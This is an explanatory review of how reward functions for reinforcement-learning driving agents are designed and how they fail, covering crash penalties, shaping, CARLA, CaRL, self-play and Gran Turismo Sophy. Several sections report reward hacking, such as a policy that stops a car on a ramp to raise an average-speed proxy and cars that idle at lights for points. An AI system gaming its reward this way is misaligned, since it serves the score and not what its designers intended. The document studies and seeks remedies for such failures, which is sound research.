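| Task | Collision penalty | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway overtaking (Min, Kim and Huh) | 10 | about 670 | 0 | about 1,350 |
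| Original CARLA reward | almost nothing | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets, points for speed | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town streets, points lost below a desired speed | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town streets, points for matching a set speed | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Junction | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
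| Driving through a crowd | about 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

In the first seven rows, the crash scores higher than the parked car. One of the seven rewards is for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards. A stricter count that excludes it is six of eight.

As in the overtaking example, the penalty can be much smaller than the reward for moving. In the fourth row, a car doing 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so the penalty of 100 cancels about a sixth of a second of driving. The reward in the fifth row fails for a different reason. The car loses points every second it is slower than its desired speed, so it loses far more points by sitting still for the full six minutes than by hitting something.

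All nine rewards rank arriving above crashing, so a car still scores higher by avoiding a collision if doing so loses little reward. But under the seven that fail, staying parked is never the better choice, even when driving is certain to end in a crash.

Nearly all the papers use discounting in training, but it doesn't fix these rewards. The fourth paper uses a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps a second. A crash 30 seconds away is 300 steps ahead, so when the car sets off, the penalty is multiplied by 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion, which makes it negligible.

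### From a probability to kilometres

The last two rows put the three outcomes in the right order, so each row has a break-even crash probability. For the junction it is (0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 16.5%, so a driver who crashes less often than that scores better than one who never sets off.

A percentage per trip is hard to judge because the trips differ in length, so Knox and colleagues convert it to distance. If q is the break-even crash probability, there are (1 − q)/q successful trips for every crash, plus half a trip that ended in the crash:

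kilometres per collision = ((1 − q)/q + 0.5) × length of a trip.

For the junction, with a path of about 20 metres, this gives 0.11 km. For the car in the crowd, q is 3.8% and the path is 40 metres, so the answer is 1.02 km. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 for that car, which doesn't fit. The penalty formula gives about −2,342 at the car's average speed, and that does yield the published 1.02 km.)

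The comparison figures for people come from police-reported crashes in the United States. To estimate the crash rate of a drunk driver of 16 or 17, Knox and colleagues multiply that age group's rate by 37, which gives roughly one collision per 2,000 km. A driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as this teenager would still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine rewards. The human figures are somewhat too low, because police don't hear about every scrape while a simulator usually registers every contact, but a factor of 2,000 is large enough to absorb the difference.

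The formula can also be solved for the penalty. In the fourth row of the table, the penalty would have to be 17,000 instead of 100 for crashing and staying parked to earn the same reward. To require no more than one collision per 2,000 km, it would have to be about 72 million.

### The original CARLA reward

Dosovitskiy and colleagues published their formula in full, and its details matter more than the short description of it suggests. At each step the car earns

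- +1 for every metre closer to the goal
- +0.05 for every km/h of speed gained
- −0.00002 for every unit of added collision damage
- −2 times the increase in the share of the car over the sidewalk
- −2 times the increase in the share of the car over the opposite lane.

Every term measures a change since the previous step, so over a whole drive the changes add up to the difference between the end and the start. A car that mounts the sidewalk loses 2 points and gets them back when it leaves. Without discounting, driving half a kilometre on the sidewalk therefore brings no net penalty, provided that the car is back on the road at the end. If it ends the drive on the sidewalk, it loses as much as it would by stopping two metres short of the goal.

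Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe damage as "cumulative impact" and give no unit or range. Knox and colleagues assume a scale from 0 to 1, on which the penalty for totally destroying the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The documentation of a later version of CARLA gives collision intensity in kg·m/s. On that scale, a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops dead registers 25,000 units and loses half a point.

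In either case, driving and crashing earns more than staying parked. A car that drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h and crashes while fully in the opposite lane earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points before the damage penalty, and a parked car earns 0. The parked car would score higher only if the damage exceeded 25 million units. If damage is measured in kg·m/s, the same car would have to hit the wall at about 60,000 km/h to cause that much.

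A collision ends a training drive in this set-up, so the effective penalty for a crash is the progress reward lost over the rest of the journey. Without discounting, that is 500 points halfway through a kilometre, but only ten points ten metres before the goal. The first author suspects that the discount factor was 0.99, in which case all future progress at 20 km/h and ten steps a second is worth at most 56 points.

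Rewarding distance travelled has another odd result, which Knox and colleagues describe for progress features in general. A car that always stops exactly halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and doesn't set out on the others, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second as a taxi.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a network on this reward for 10 million steps, about 12 days of driving. They compared it with a modular system, which had separate parts for perception, planning and control, and with a network that imitated 14 hours of recorded driving. The figures below are the average kilometres driven between infractions in the training town with traffic.

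| Infraction | Modular | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite lane | 10.2 | 33.4 | 0.18 |
| Sidewalk | 18.3 | 12.9 | 0.75 |
| Hit an object | 10.0 | 5.38 | 0.42 |
| Hit a car | 16.4 | 3.26 | 0.58 |
| Hit a pedestrian | 18.9 | 6.35 | 17.8 |

One would expect the car to wander across lanes and sidewalks as it did, because it can earn back the penalties. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because the car reached its destination in only 7% of these drives, against 77% for the modular system and 83% for imitation. Arriving earns the highest return, so a car that rarely arrives hasn't learned to maximise its reward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues blame the brittleness of reinforcement learning, the difficulty of town driving and the lack of data augmentation (artificial variation in the training images). They didn't report the return, which would have helped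 to distinguish poor learning from a poorly designed reward.

They suggest that the car rarely hit pedestrians because the reward penalised it heavily for doing so. But the printed formula gives all collision damage the same weight, so this explanation holds only if hitting a pedestrian registers as far more damage than hitting a wall. The simulated pedestrians also try to avoid vehicles, which may partly explain the low collision rate. The figure isn't stable either, since a CARLA benchmark page (2018) reports an average of 5.4 km between pedestrian collisions over three runs of the reinforcement-learning driver in training conditions, instead of 17.8 km.

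### Paying for habits

Knox and colleagues count at least the lane term of such rewards, and possibly the sidewalk term, as shaping, since overlapping the opposite lane matters mainly because it leads to collisions. Thirteen of the 19 papers shape their rewards, two more arguably do, and four don't. The shaped rewards encourage habits such as passing other cars, steering straight, staying in the lane centre and not changing lanes, each of which is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

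Reward features can conflict with each other. For example, saving fuel discourages hard acceleration, which a car sometimes needs to avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues argue that because people care about both fuel and crashes, trading one for the other can make the drive better overall if the weights are right. But a car that gives up safety to stay in the centre of its lane gains nothing that anyone wanted.

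Ng, Harada and Russell published the best-known safe way to shape a reward in 1999. It adds rewards for changes in some quantity, and these cancel over the drive, so the best policy stays the same. The sidewalk and lane terms in CARLA come close to this form, so they can guide a car early in training but do almost nothing to keep a trained car off the sidewalk. A designer who is worried about people getting hurt on the sidewalk needs to penalize every step the car spends there.

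The opposite case is a racing car that Jaritz and colleagues trained in 2018 for *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its reward at each step is

v(cos α − d),

where v is speed along the track, α is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the middle of the road. These payments don't cancel. A car pointing straight ahead with d = 0.2 gets 80% of its speed as reward, so it must go 25% faster than in the centre just to break even. Racing drivers normally use the full width of the road to straighten a bend. Jaritz and colleagues observed that their car did not take the best trajectories, partly because it "will always try to remain in the track center".

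They also tried a version that penalizes only distance beyond half the road's width, which in principle leaves the car free to choose its line. Of the eight closely examined papers with shaping, only theirs discussed the shaping's undesirable effects, and only one other acknowledged the shaping at all. None of the eight separated the shaping from the reward meant to measure good driving.

### Tuning until the car drives well

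Eight of the author groups told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards. All eight wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, looked at what it did, and adjusted the weights or features until they were satisfied.

This probably explains why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, such as cars driving in circles to collect progress points. The designers would have noticed and changed the reward. It also means that a published reward has been tuned for one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. Nobody has checked how the car behaves when it is trained for longer or when the reward is used in heavier traffic. A comparison of several algorithms on that reward will also tend to favour the one the designer used while tuning.

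Knox and colleagues accept that a designer may freely tune shaping terms that are separate from the true reward, and may correct the true reward after realising that it measures the wrong outcome. They object when a designer changes the definition of good driving because the learner has difficulty with it. In 2021 they knew of no research on how designing rewards by trial and error affects the results.

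*Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes using a language model to write and adjust the reward. The researchers gave the model, mostly Claude 3 Haiku, a description of the task and the code of a highway simulator with the reward function removed. The model wrote several candidate rewards. The researchers trained a driver on each for 20,000 steps, told the model how the best one had performed, and asked for new candidates. After five rounds, drivers trained on the generated rewards had a success rate 22% higher, on average across three kinds of traffic, than drivers trained on the simulator's hand-written reward.

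This automates the same loop of writing, training and adjusting. A person still has to define success, which Han and colleagues did as 40 decision frames without a collision. By that measure, a slow car does as well as a fast one. The hand-written reward was not adjusted to this target, but it had the advantage of training settings that its designers had tuned for it.

Han and colleagues print an example of a revision that changes the result of the crash-against-idle test. The model's earlier version scored collisions, speed and lane, each between 0 and 1, and used the lowest of the three as the reward. A stationary car has a speed score near 0, so it earns about 0 over 40 frames. A car that drives perfectly for 20 frames and then crashes earns 20, so this version fails the test. The revised version adds the scores with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A stationary car in the right-hand lane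 now earns 0.8 per frame, or 32 over the 40 frames. A car that crashes after 20 perfect frames earns 20.4 if the crash ends the drive, and a car that drives perfectly for all 40 earns 40.

So the revision passes, because it gives 0.6 for every frame without a collision. Its break-even crash probability is 8/19.6, or 41% per drive, which no passenger would accept. If a frame lasts one second and the car travels at 25 m/s, that is one collision every 2 km, slightly stricter than any of the nine older rewards. The model produced the revision using feedback about training results. No step in the loop checks how much risk the new formula allows, though a designer could easily add one.

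### The car that never moves

Low collision penalties have a practical purpose. A beginner crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it first learns to stay where it is. Suppose that an arrival earns 100 points and a crash earns only its penalty. Setting off is then worthwhile for a driver who crashes on half its trips only if the penalty is below 100, but for one who crashes once in a thousand trips, it is worthwhile up to 99,900. A penalty that suits a trained driver would therefore keep a beginner parked, and it would never improve.

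Knox and colleagues accept the problem but disagree that the reward should be lenient. They argue that the right penalty for a crash doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or using leniency only as temporary shaping, with a low initial penalty that rises to its true value by the end of training as the car improves. They did not test either approach in an experiment.

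Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, trained one policy, PHASE, to drive all the cars and lorries in a scene. Each vehicle has a target speed and a goal, usually 50 to 130 metres away. During training, the penalties for collisions and leaving the road rise to 2.69 times their initial size, while a bonus for progress fades to zero. Removing both this schedule and a parallel one that makes the traffic denser lowered the success rate in the final test from 96.3% to 83.9% and raised the share of vehicles hitting the road edge from 1.2% to 7.8%. Because the experiment removed both schedules together, it supports gradual training but doesn't show how much the rising penalties contributed.

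The final weight is still modest. These are the terms at the end of training:

| Feature | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +3.3, cut to a tenth for the wrong speed and again for the wrong heading |
| Touching no lane boundary | +0.005 per step |
| Causing a collision | −2.69 |
| Hitting the road edge | −2.42 |
| Turning so far that the goal lies behind | −22.3 × distance to the goal |
| Wrong heading near the goal | −0.09 × error, per step |
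| Missing the target speed | −0.07 × difference, per step |

Qiu and colleagues don't state the length of a step or whether a collision ends the drive. The totals here are based on ten steps a second, a drive that ends at the collision, a goal 100 metres away and a target speed of 20 m/s, with speed measured in m/s. A car that arrives correctly takes 50 steps and earns 3.55, while one that causes a crash halfway gets −2.57. A car that stands still for the same five seconds loses about 1.4 points per step, or 70 in total. The reward fails this comparison badly, because a car loses more points by standing still for two steps than by causing the crash.

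Standing still in a motorway lane is not safe, though. For their own highway example, Knox and colleagues instead gave a return of 0 to a car that never enters the road. With that baseline, the PHASE reward passes the test, with a break-even crash probability of 3.55/6.12, or 58%. This is equivalent to one collision every 120 metres, about the same rate as for the junction reward from 2018. With the collision penalty used at the start of training and no progress bonus, the break-even probability would have been 80%.

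On a motorway, whether to slow down is the more important choice. Slowing by 3 m/s for one second halfway along the same drive loses 2.1 points. Doing so to prevent a collision raises the expected score only if the probability of that collision would otherwise be above about 34%.

The collision rule also has a possible loophole. It penalizes only the vehicle behind, or both vehicles if neither is clearly behind the other. A car that cuts in too sharply for the car behind to brake in time therefore receives no penalty if that car hits it. Qiu and colleagues introduced the rule because it made training more stable, and they don't report any cars exploiting it.

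In the test, PHASE drove in 512 ten-second scenes from recordings of German motorways, and an average of 0.7% of vehicles were involved in collisions with others. That is far lower than a 58% threshold might suggest, because in most scenes a car can reach its goal without a collision or much loss of speed, so the reward seldom involves a trade-off between the two. Even at 40 m/s, the top of the policy's range, a vehicle covers only 400 metres in ten seconds, which works out to at most about 57 km per collision, compared with roughly 2,000 km for the drunk teenager. However, these scenes all contain lane changes and are harder than ordinary motorway driving, and PHASE is meant to supply simulated traffic rather than to carry passengers.

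## What stronger training does to a flawed reward

A poorly trained driver can be safer than a well-trained one if the reward function is flawed. When the highest-scoring behaviour is dangerous or absurd, a weak learner may never find it, so the designer sees ordinary driving and assumes that the weights are right. More capable training could expose the flaw, but it could also prevent the mistakes that caused most of the crashes. Experiments published between 2022 and 2026 found both effects.

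### Average speed instead of travel time

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote two reward functions for each task in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained on a *proxy*, a stand-in a designer might plausibly write, and used the *true* reward only to judge the result. In their main driving task, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which a car speeds up when the road is clear and slows down behind another car. The trained policy sets the acceleration of the rest. It observes the position and speed of each car it controls, and of the cars directly in front and behind. The true reward favours short travel times and gentle acceleration.

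The proxies for this task and a related one, in which a highway narrows from four lanes to one, contain three kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Proxy | Did the true reward fall as the network grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Penalizes acceleration too little | No |
| Wrong weight | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed replaces travel time | Yes, abruptly |
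| Too narrow a scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |

Pan and colleagues varied the learner's ability by changing the width and depth of its neural networks, which multiplied the number of parameters by 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. When the proxy was average speed, small networks let the ramp car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp and left it there, which raised the proxy score but lowered the true score.

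Some invented figures show why. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway at 25 m/s, and letting one more in slows them to 23 m/s while the newcomer does 20 m/s. The average speed is 22.9 m/s if the car merges and 23.8 m/s if it stays stopped on the ramp. Over a kilometre, the merge delays the other 20 drivers by about 3.5 seconds each, or 70 seconds in total, while the stopped car loses a second for every second it waits. Its wait can therefore raise the average travel time without limit, but its effect on the average speed is limited because it is only one of 21 cars.

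Pan and colleagues also rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy score stayed roughly constant and the true score fell. They tested longer training only in a video game, where both scores rose at first and the true score later fell. Their evidence on driving therefore comes from bigger networks and finer steps.

Stronger training lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies tested, across four tasks that also included pandemic policy and insulin dosing. A designer could not easily have identified those five in advance. Pan and colleagues found that drives that scored well on the proxy usually scored well on the true reward too, even where the two later diverged with training. Only the average-speed proxy on the ramp correlated negatively with the true reward.

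They then tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small network they trusted. On the average-speed task, the best of three detectors gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one about 71% of the time. The other two managed 53% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%. (Stopping is simpler than merging, and Pan and colleagues don't explain why it took a larger network to find it.)

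The failure in these 2022 results is reproducible. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same behaviour under the same proxy, where the controlled car stops indefinitely and blocks everyone behind it on the ramp. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still use the task to test remedies. The task is now a standard test for such methods, but it provides little evidence of how often working designers make this mistake.

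### Adding terms or multiplying them

The ramp reward measured the wrong thing, but a reward can also measure sensible things and combine them badly. Roach, a CARLA driver from 2021, learned from a sum of scores for matching a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules computed at every step. If each score runs from 0 to 1 (a simplification), a car standing still in the centre of its lane and pointing the right way gets 0 for speed but 2 out of 3 in total, because the two good scores offset the bad one. The stationary car in Han and colleagues' weighted sum received 0.8 per frame for the same reason.

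Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the sum with a product. At each step their driver earns

reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T.

Each factor p is 1 as long as the car obeys the corresponding rule, and smaller when it doesn't:

| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| On the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Away from the lane centre | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
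| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
| A collision predicted within one second | 0.5 |
| Harsh acceleration, braking or turning | between 0.5 and 1 |

Serious infractions end the drive. These are collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The final penalty, T, is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise.

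Under this formula, progress on the sidewalk earns no reward, so nothing else the car does well can make up for driving there. The original CARLA reward, by contrast, cancelled out its sidewalk penalty when the car returned to the road. Multiplying also removes one problem with units. Doubling the scale of the progress feature doubles the reward for legal and illegal driving alike, so the factors keep their effect, although T becomes relatively smaller. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) criticises most driving rewards for adding their terms into one number and so losing the order of priority among them, and a factor of 0 restores some of that order.

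A penalty that multiplies the progress reward has no effect when the car isn't moving, so a driver who brakes violently to a halt would not be penalised. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the comfort and predicted-collision penalties in force for the next 500 steps in CARLA, or 50 seconds at the training rate. They also keep one piece of reward shaping, the lane-centre factor, because the car ignored lanes without it.

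CaRL's reward fails the crash-against-idle test. A car that completes half its route perfectly and then crashes earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while one that never sets off earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the penalty T small so that a beginner doesn't learn to stay parked.

Multiplying the reward terms prevents speed from making up for driving on a sidewalk, but it doesn't make the loss from a crash realistic, so the reward still favours taking high risks. Training used a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second. On a kilometre-long route, at the trained car's average of 16.4 km/h, all future progress is worth about 4.6 points. Waiting two seconds at a junction delays that progress and loses about 0.8 points, while a crash loses the whole 4.6 and adds a 1-point penalty. Waiting is therefore better only if going ahead carries a crash risk above about 15%.

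### What happened when training grew

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards on 36 CARLA routes, each one to two kilometres long and full of staged emergencies. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a further factor for each infraction. They varied the *mini-batch*, the number of time steps the learning algorithm averages over before each adjustment to the network. Large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel, so they are the practical way to train on much more driving. The figures are averages across training runs, with standard deviations.

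| Training | Roach's sum | CaRL's product |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch of 256 | 34 ± 7 | 21 ± 11 |
| Mini-batch of 1,024 | 2 ± 2 | 38 ± 3 |
| Mini-batch of 16,384, 300 million steps | not reported | 64 ± 2 |

With small mini-batches, the sum works better because it gives the learner guidance at every step, while the product leaves it to discover most of driving on its own. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that oversimplified rewards can trap a learner in a *local optimum*, where every small change lowers the score even though much better driving is possible. With the larger mini-batch, the sum trapped the learner in one. On many routes the car stayed still and collected points for its position and heading.

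This failure differs from the one on the ramp, where Pan and colleagues' large networks scored very well on a bad reward. The stationary Roach car scored badly on its own reward, which also gives credit for speed. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer, so it may have needed longer. Training apparently still used about 10 million steps of driving, so quadrupling the mini-batch size cut the number of network updates to a quarter. Jaeger and colleagues report no 300-million-step run with the summed reward, so it is unknown whether the car would have recovered.

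Roach's reward had a loophole. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car there gets the full speed score. CARLA's lights have long red phases and short green ones, and early in training some cars waited through the green. If a light were red for 30 seconds and green for 10, a car that never left would get the full speed score three-quarters of the time, with no risk of hitting anything in the junction. More training helped in this case. Many of the drivers eventually learned to go on green, although they still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably because stopping at the next red would earn the full speed score.

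CaRL scored 64 points, while Roach trained by its original recipe scored 22. That gap overstates the effect of the reward, because CaRL also had 30 times as much training, better settings and a wider view of the road. Training CaRL for 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with a larger mini-batch, raised its score from 31 to 64. A rule-based planner still did better, at 73, though it gets advance information about each staged emergency.

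The same researchers found the best evidence that products do not always beat sums. They moved CaRL to nuPlan, a simulator based on 15-second recordings of real traffic. At first the cars drove aggressively, because a car that had finished its route had no more reward to lose by crashing. They fixed this by adding a bonus for every step survived, worth 60 of the 100 available points. The final version scored 91.3 when other cars replayed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted. When the researchers turned the factors for comfort, speeding and predicted collisions back into terms of a sum, the scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1.

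That version also trained for twice as many steps and used the weights from nuPlan's own scoring formula, so some improvement was to be expected. There was also less risk of the car learning to stand still, because each nuPlan car starts at the recorded human driver's speed and can't avoid driving. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same summed reward made the driving worse.

### Half an hour of human driving

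In CaRL, the other cars follow scripts, recordings or simple rules. In self-play, copies of the policy drive all or most of the cars, so they improve together. This makes it easy to generate a lot of practice, but the policy learns to interact with copies of itself rather than with people.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how far behaviour departs from the intention behind a reward. Their simple reward gives +1 for coming within two metres of a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The scenes come from nine-second recordings by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Training lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

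On new scenes, this driver collided in 1.0% of cases when copies of itself drove all the other vehicles. When the other road users followed their recorded human paths, it collided in 2.7% of cases and was at fault in 2.1%. A car counts as at fault if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it, which excludes most cases of being hit from behind. The driver swerved around people, cut in, and drove through narrow gaps, which can work well enough if every other car does the same.

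Pure self-play also produced faster driving, although the reward had no term for speed. A drive lasted 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the more human-like version below. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53. The faster drive saves only 2.6 seconds, but it has the higher expected score up to a crash risk of about 10%, assuming a crash would end it halfway through.

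Cornelisse and colleagues then added human driving in two steps:

1. They trained a network to imitate the human driver of Waymo's own car in 200 recordings, 30 minutes in total, and froze it.
2. They repeated the self-play from scratch with an extra penalty, 0.075 × D(imitator ‖ policy). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when both networks give every action the same probability, and grows large when the policy neglects actions that the imitator considers likely.

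The imitator is a poor driver. Alone among recorded traffic, it reaches its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes. The policy tied to it does so in 97%, so reinforcement learning evidently corrects most of its mistakes. These are the results among recorded traffic, in percent of scenes:

| Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal cleanly |
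|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

At-fault collisions fell by two-thirds with half an hour of data. The overall success rate barely changed because the car left the road more often, but only the improvement appears in the abstract. The driving style changed more clearly. The car's average distance ahead of or behind the recorded human fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6, and in the videos it keeps larger gaps and gives way at junctions. The remaining collisions were milder, and the share with an impact above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, which is only about one collision.

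A score for resemblance to human traffic rose from 0.680 to 0.725 and did not improve with more data. SMART, a pure imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings, scored higher, at 0.755, but it had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% and finished fewer drives, so a higher resemblance score did not mean safer driving.

Cornelisse and colleagues found that in pure self-play, without the penalty, the policy's action probabilities moved further from the imitator's throughout training. Policies trained with and without the penalty still ended up about equally good at reaching goals. This shows that the driving style drifted, but not that collisions with people increased.

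More varied training had the opposite effect, and it improved safety far more than adding human data did. On the 200 test scenes with the most crossing paths, raising the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut at-fault collisions from 46.2% to 4.9% without human data, and from 34.6% to 2.6% with 30 minutes of it.

The recordings are an imperfect substitute for people because they can't react. When cars following the Intelligent Driver Model replaced the recorded traffic in those 200 scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes of it and 3.6% with three hours, each ±0.4. Human data had a much weaker effect here than in the main result. The advantage over imitation also nearly disappears in the hard scenes, where SMART had an at-fault collision rate of 2.7% among recorded traffic.

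### Whether designing rewards is brittle

Cornelisse and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid reward engineering, which they call labour-intensive and brittle. Their main example is Gigaflow, a self-play driver from 2025 whose reward has nine tuned terms. But their experiments don't test the claim, because they compare their driver with plain self-play and imitation, not with a driver trained on an engineered reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) makes half of the missing comparison, using two self-play networks that differ only in their rewards. One reward covers only goals, collisions and leaving the road, and the other adds nearly all of Gigaflow's terms.

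Engineered rewards have produced good results. PHASE drove well on German motorways with a hand-weighted sum as its reward. Jaeger and colleagues report that Gigaflow scores 93.8 on nuPlan with reacting traffic, slightly above their own best score. Neither reward collapsed under training at a very large scale.

The evidence for brittleness comes from changing the set-up around a reward that already worked. Roach's summed reward failed when the mini-batch grew. CaRL's product reward, which Jaeger and colleagues designed to be simple, produced aggressive drivers when used in a simulator with shorter scenes. PHASE did clearly worse without its training schedules. So it seems fair to call a reward brittle when someone reuses it elsewhere, but not to predict that careful tuning will fail.

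Designers still have to tune the system when they use human data. They have to set the weight of the penalty for departing from the imitator, here 0.075, and choose which drivers to imitate. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the expert drivers of Waymo's cars, partly because they couldn't vouch for the driving of anyone else in the recordings. Imitating those drivers brings in their style as well as their competence, so a designer who wanted a bolder or more timid car would need different recordings or different weights. The network has inputs for the three reward weights and the strength of the human penalty, but these experiments kept all four fixed.

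## Aggressive and timid racing in Gran Turismo

Racing has two simple measures of how aggressively a car drives, the number of places it gains and the number of other cars it hits. Gran Turismo, a series of PlayStation games with realistic physics, is therefore used to test driving styles. Sony's researchers first used it to build a car that races hard but fairly, and later to learn weights for deliberately aggressive and timid cars.

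### The reward behind Gran Turismo Sophy

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe Gran Turismo Sophy, a neural network that beat four of the world's best players in a team event in 2021. It chooses its steering and its throttle or braking ten times a second. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight terms:

| Term | Effect at each step |
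|---|---|
| Progress | + metres advanced along the centre line, but nothing while off course |
| Off course | − time off course × speed squared |
| Wall | − time touching a wall × speed squared |
| Tyre slip | − an amount that grows as the tyres slide sideways |
| Passing | + metres gained on each nearby opponent, − metres lost |
| Any collision | −1 for touching another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end collision | − squared difference in velocity when hitting a car in front |
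| Unsporting collision | −1 more for kinds of contact that stewards would probably punish |

The team tuned the weights by hand, separately for each of three tracks. The reward terms also differ by track. Only the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, has the unsporting-collision penalty. It has no tyre-slip penalty, and its off-course penalty uses speed instead of speed squared. Squaring makes the penalty much larger. At 200 km/h, a tenth of a second off course gives a raw squared penalty of 4,000 (with time in seconds), while the car advances less than six metres, so even with a tiny weight the penalty can be severe.

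Alone on the track, the car needed only the first four terms. Within a day or two of training, it was faster than 95% of the human players in the reference data. But in traffic it learned to stay behind a fast opponent and earn the progress reward without risking a collision, so the designers added the passing term.

The passing reward counts opponents up to 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. A car that drops back loses what it gained, so it can't earn points by passing the same opponent over and over. The loss doesn't fully cancel the gain, though, because future rewards are discounted, and a loss ten seconds later counts for only about 35% as much as an immediate gain. This may help explain a weakness that Wurman and colleagues noticed in Sophy, which takes the first chance to pass on a straight even when that leaves the opponent enough road to pass it back.

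### Why fault is hard to write as a feature

In organised races, human stewards decide who caused a collision. They accept a little accidental contact. When they penalise a driver, the game slows that car to 100 km/h in certain zones. Their rules are ambiguous, and their verdicts depend on context, including what happens to the cars just after the collision.

The game reports when two cars touch, but not who deserves a penalty. A light tap may be harmless if both cars carry on but serious if one spins two seconds later, and the two cases can look identical at the moment of contact.

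Wurman and colleagues tried several formulas that assigned blame from the situation at the time of the collision. As the team tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting cars much too aggressive. The researchers don't explain this, but one likely reason is that the car gets no penalty for contact the formula excuses, so it doesn't learn to leave room for another driver's mistake. The collision rule in PHASE has the same gap, because it doesn't penalize a car that cuts in and gets hit from behind.

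Sophy has to allow for other drivers' mistakes. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and if Sophy hits the back of that car, Sophy gets the penalty. An agent that has practised only against copies of itself isn't prepared for this. The designers therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of opponents and penalised every collision regardless of fault, adding extra penalties for the kinds of collision that were probably unacceptable.

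### Between too aggressive and too timid

The no-fault penalty isn't enough on its own, because a car can reduce its collisions by staying away from other cars. When the designers raised this penalty on Sarthe, the car became very timid. They added the unsporting-collision penalty instead. It applies when Sophy rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a curve unless the other car hit it from behind. This increases the penalty for careless contact without adding as much to the risk of racing close to another car.

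To test the balance between aggression and timidity, Sophy's developers raced four copies of each trial policy against four copies of the finished Sophy. They counted team points and "questionable collisions", a rough indication of possible penalties. Removing parts of the reward's collision penalties made the car notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged these versions much too unsportsmanlike.

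Changing the opponents also changed the driving style, even when the weights stayed the same. A car trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

Sophy's driving style kept shifting even after training had levelled off, as the network got slightly better at one manoeuvre and slightly worse at another. The team saved thousands of versions, filtered them by lap time, time off course and collisions, and had a committee choose among the rest. Test drivers then raced against the finalists and reported what they were like as opponents. Human selection therefore shaped the published Sophy, as did the reward weights.

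Sophy raced a team of four leading Japanese players twice, with four cars on each side and three races per event. The humans won on 2 July 2021, by 86 points to 70. The researchers then enlarged the network, improved the training and the mix of opponents, and made small modifications to the features and rewards. On 21 October, Sophy won by 104 to 52. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the improvement can't be credited to the reward.

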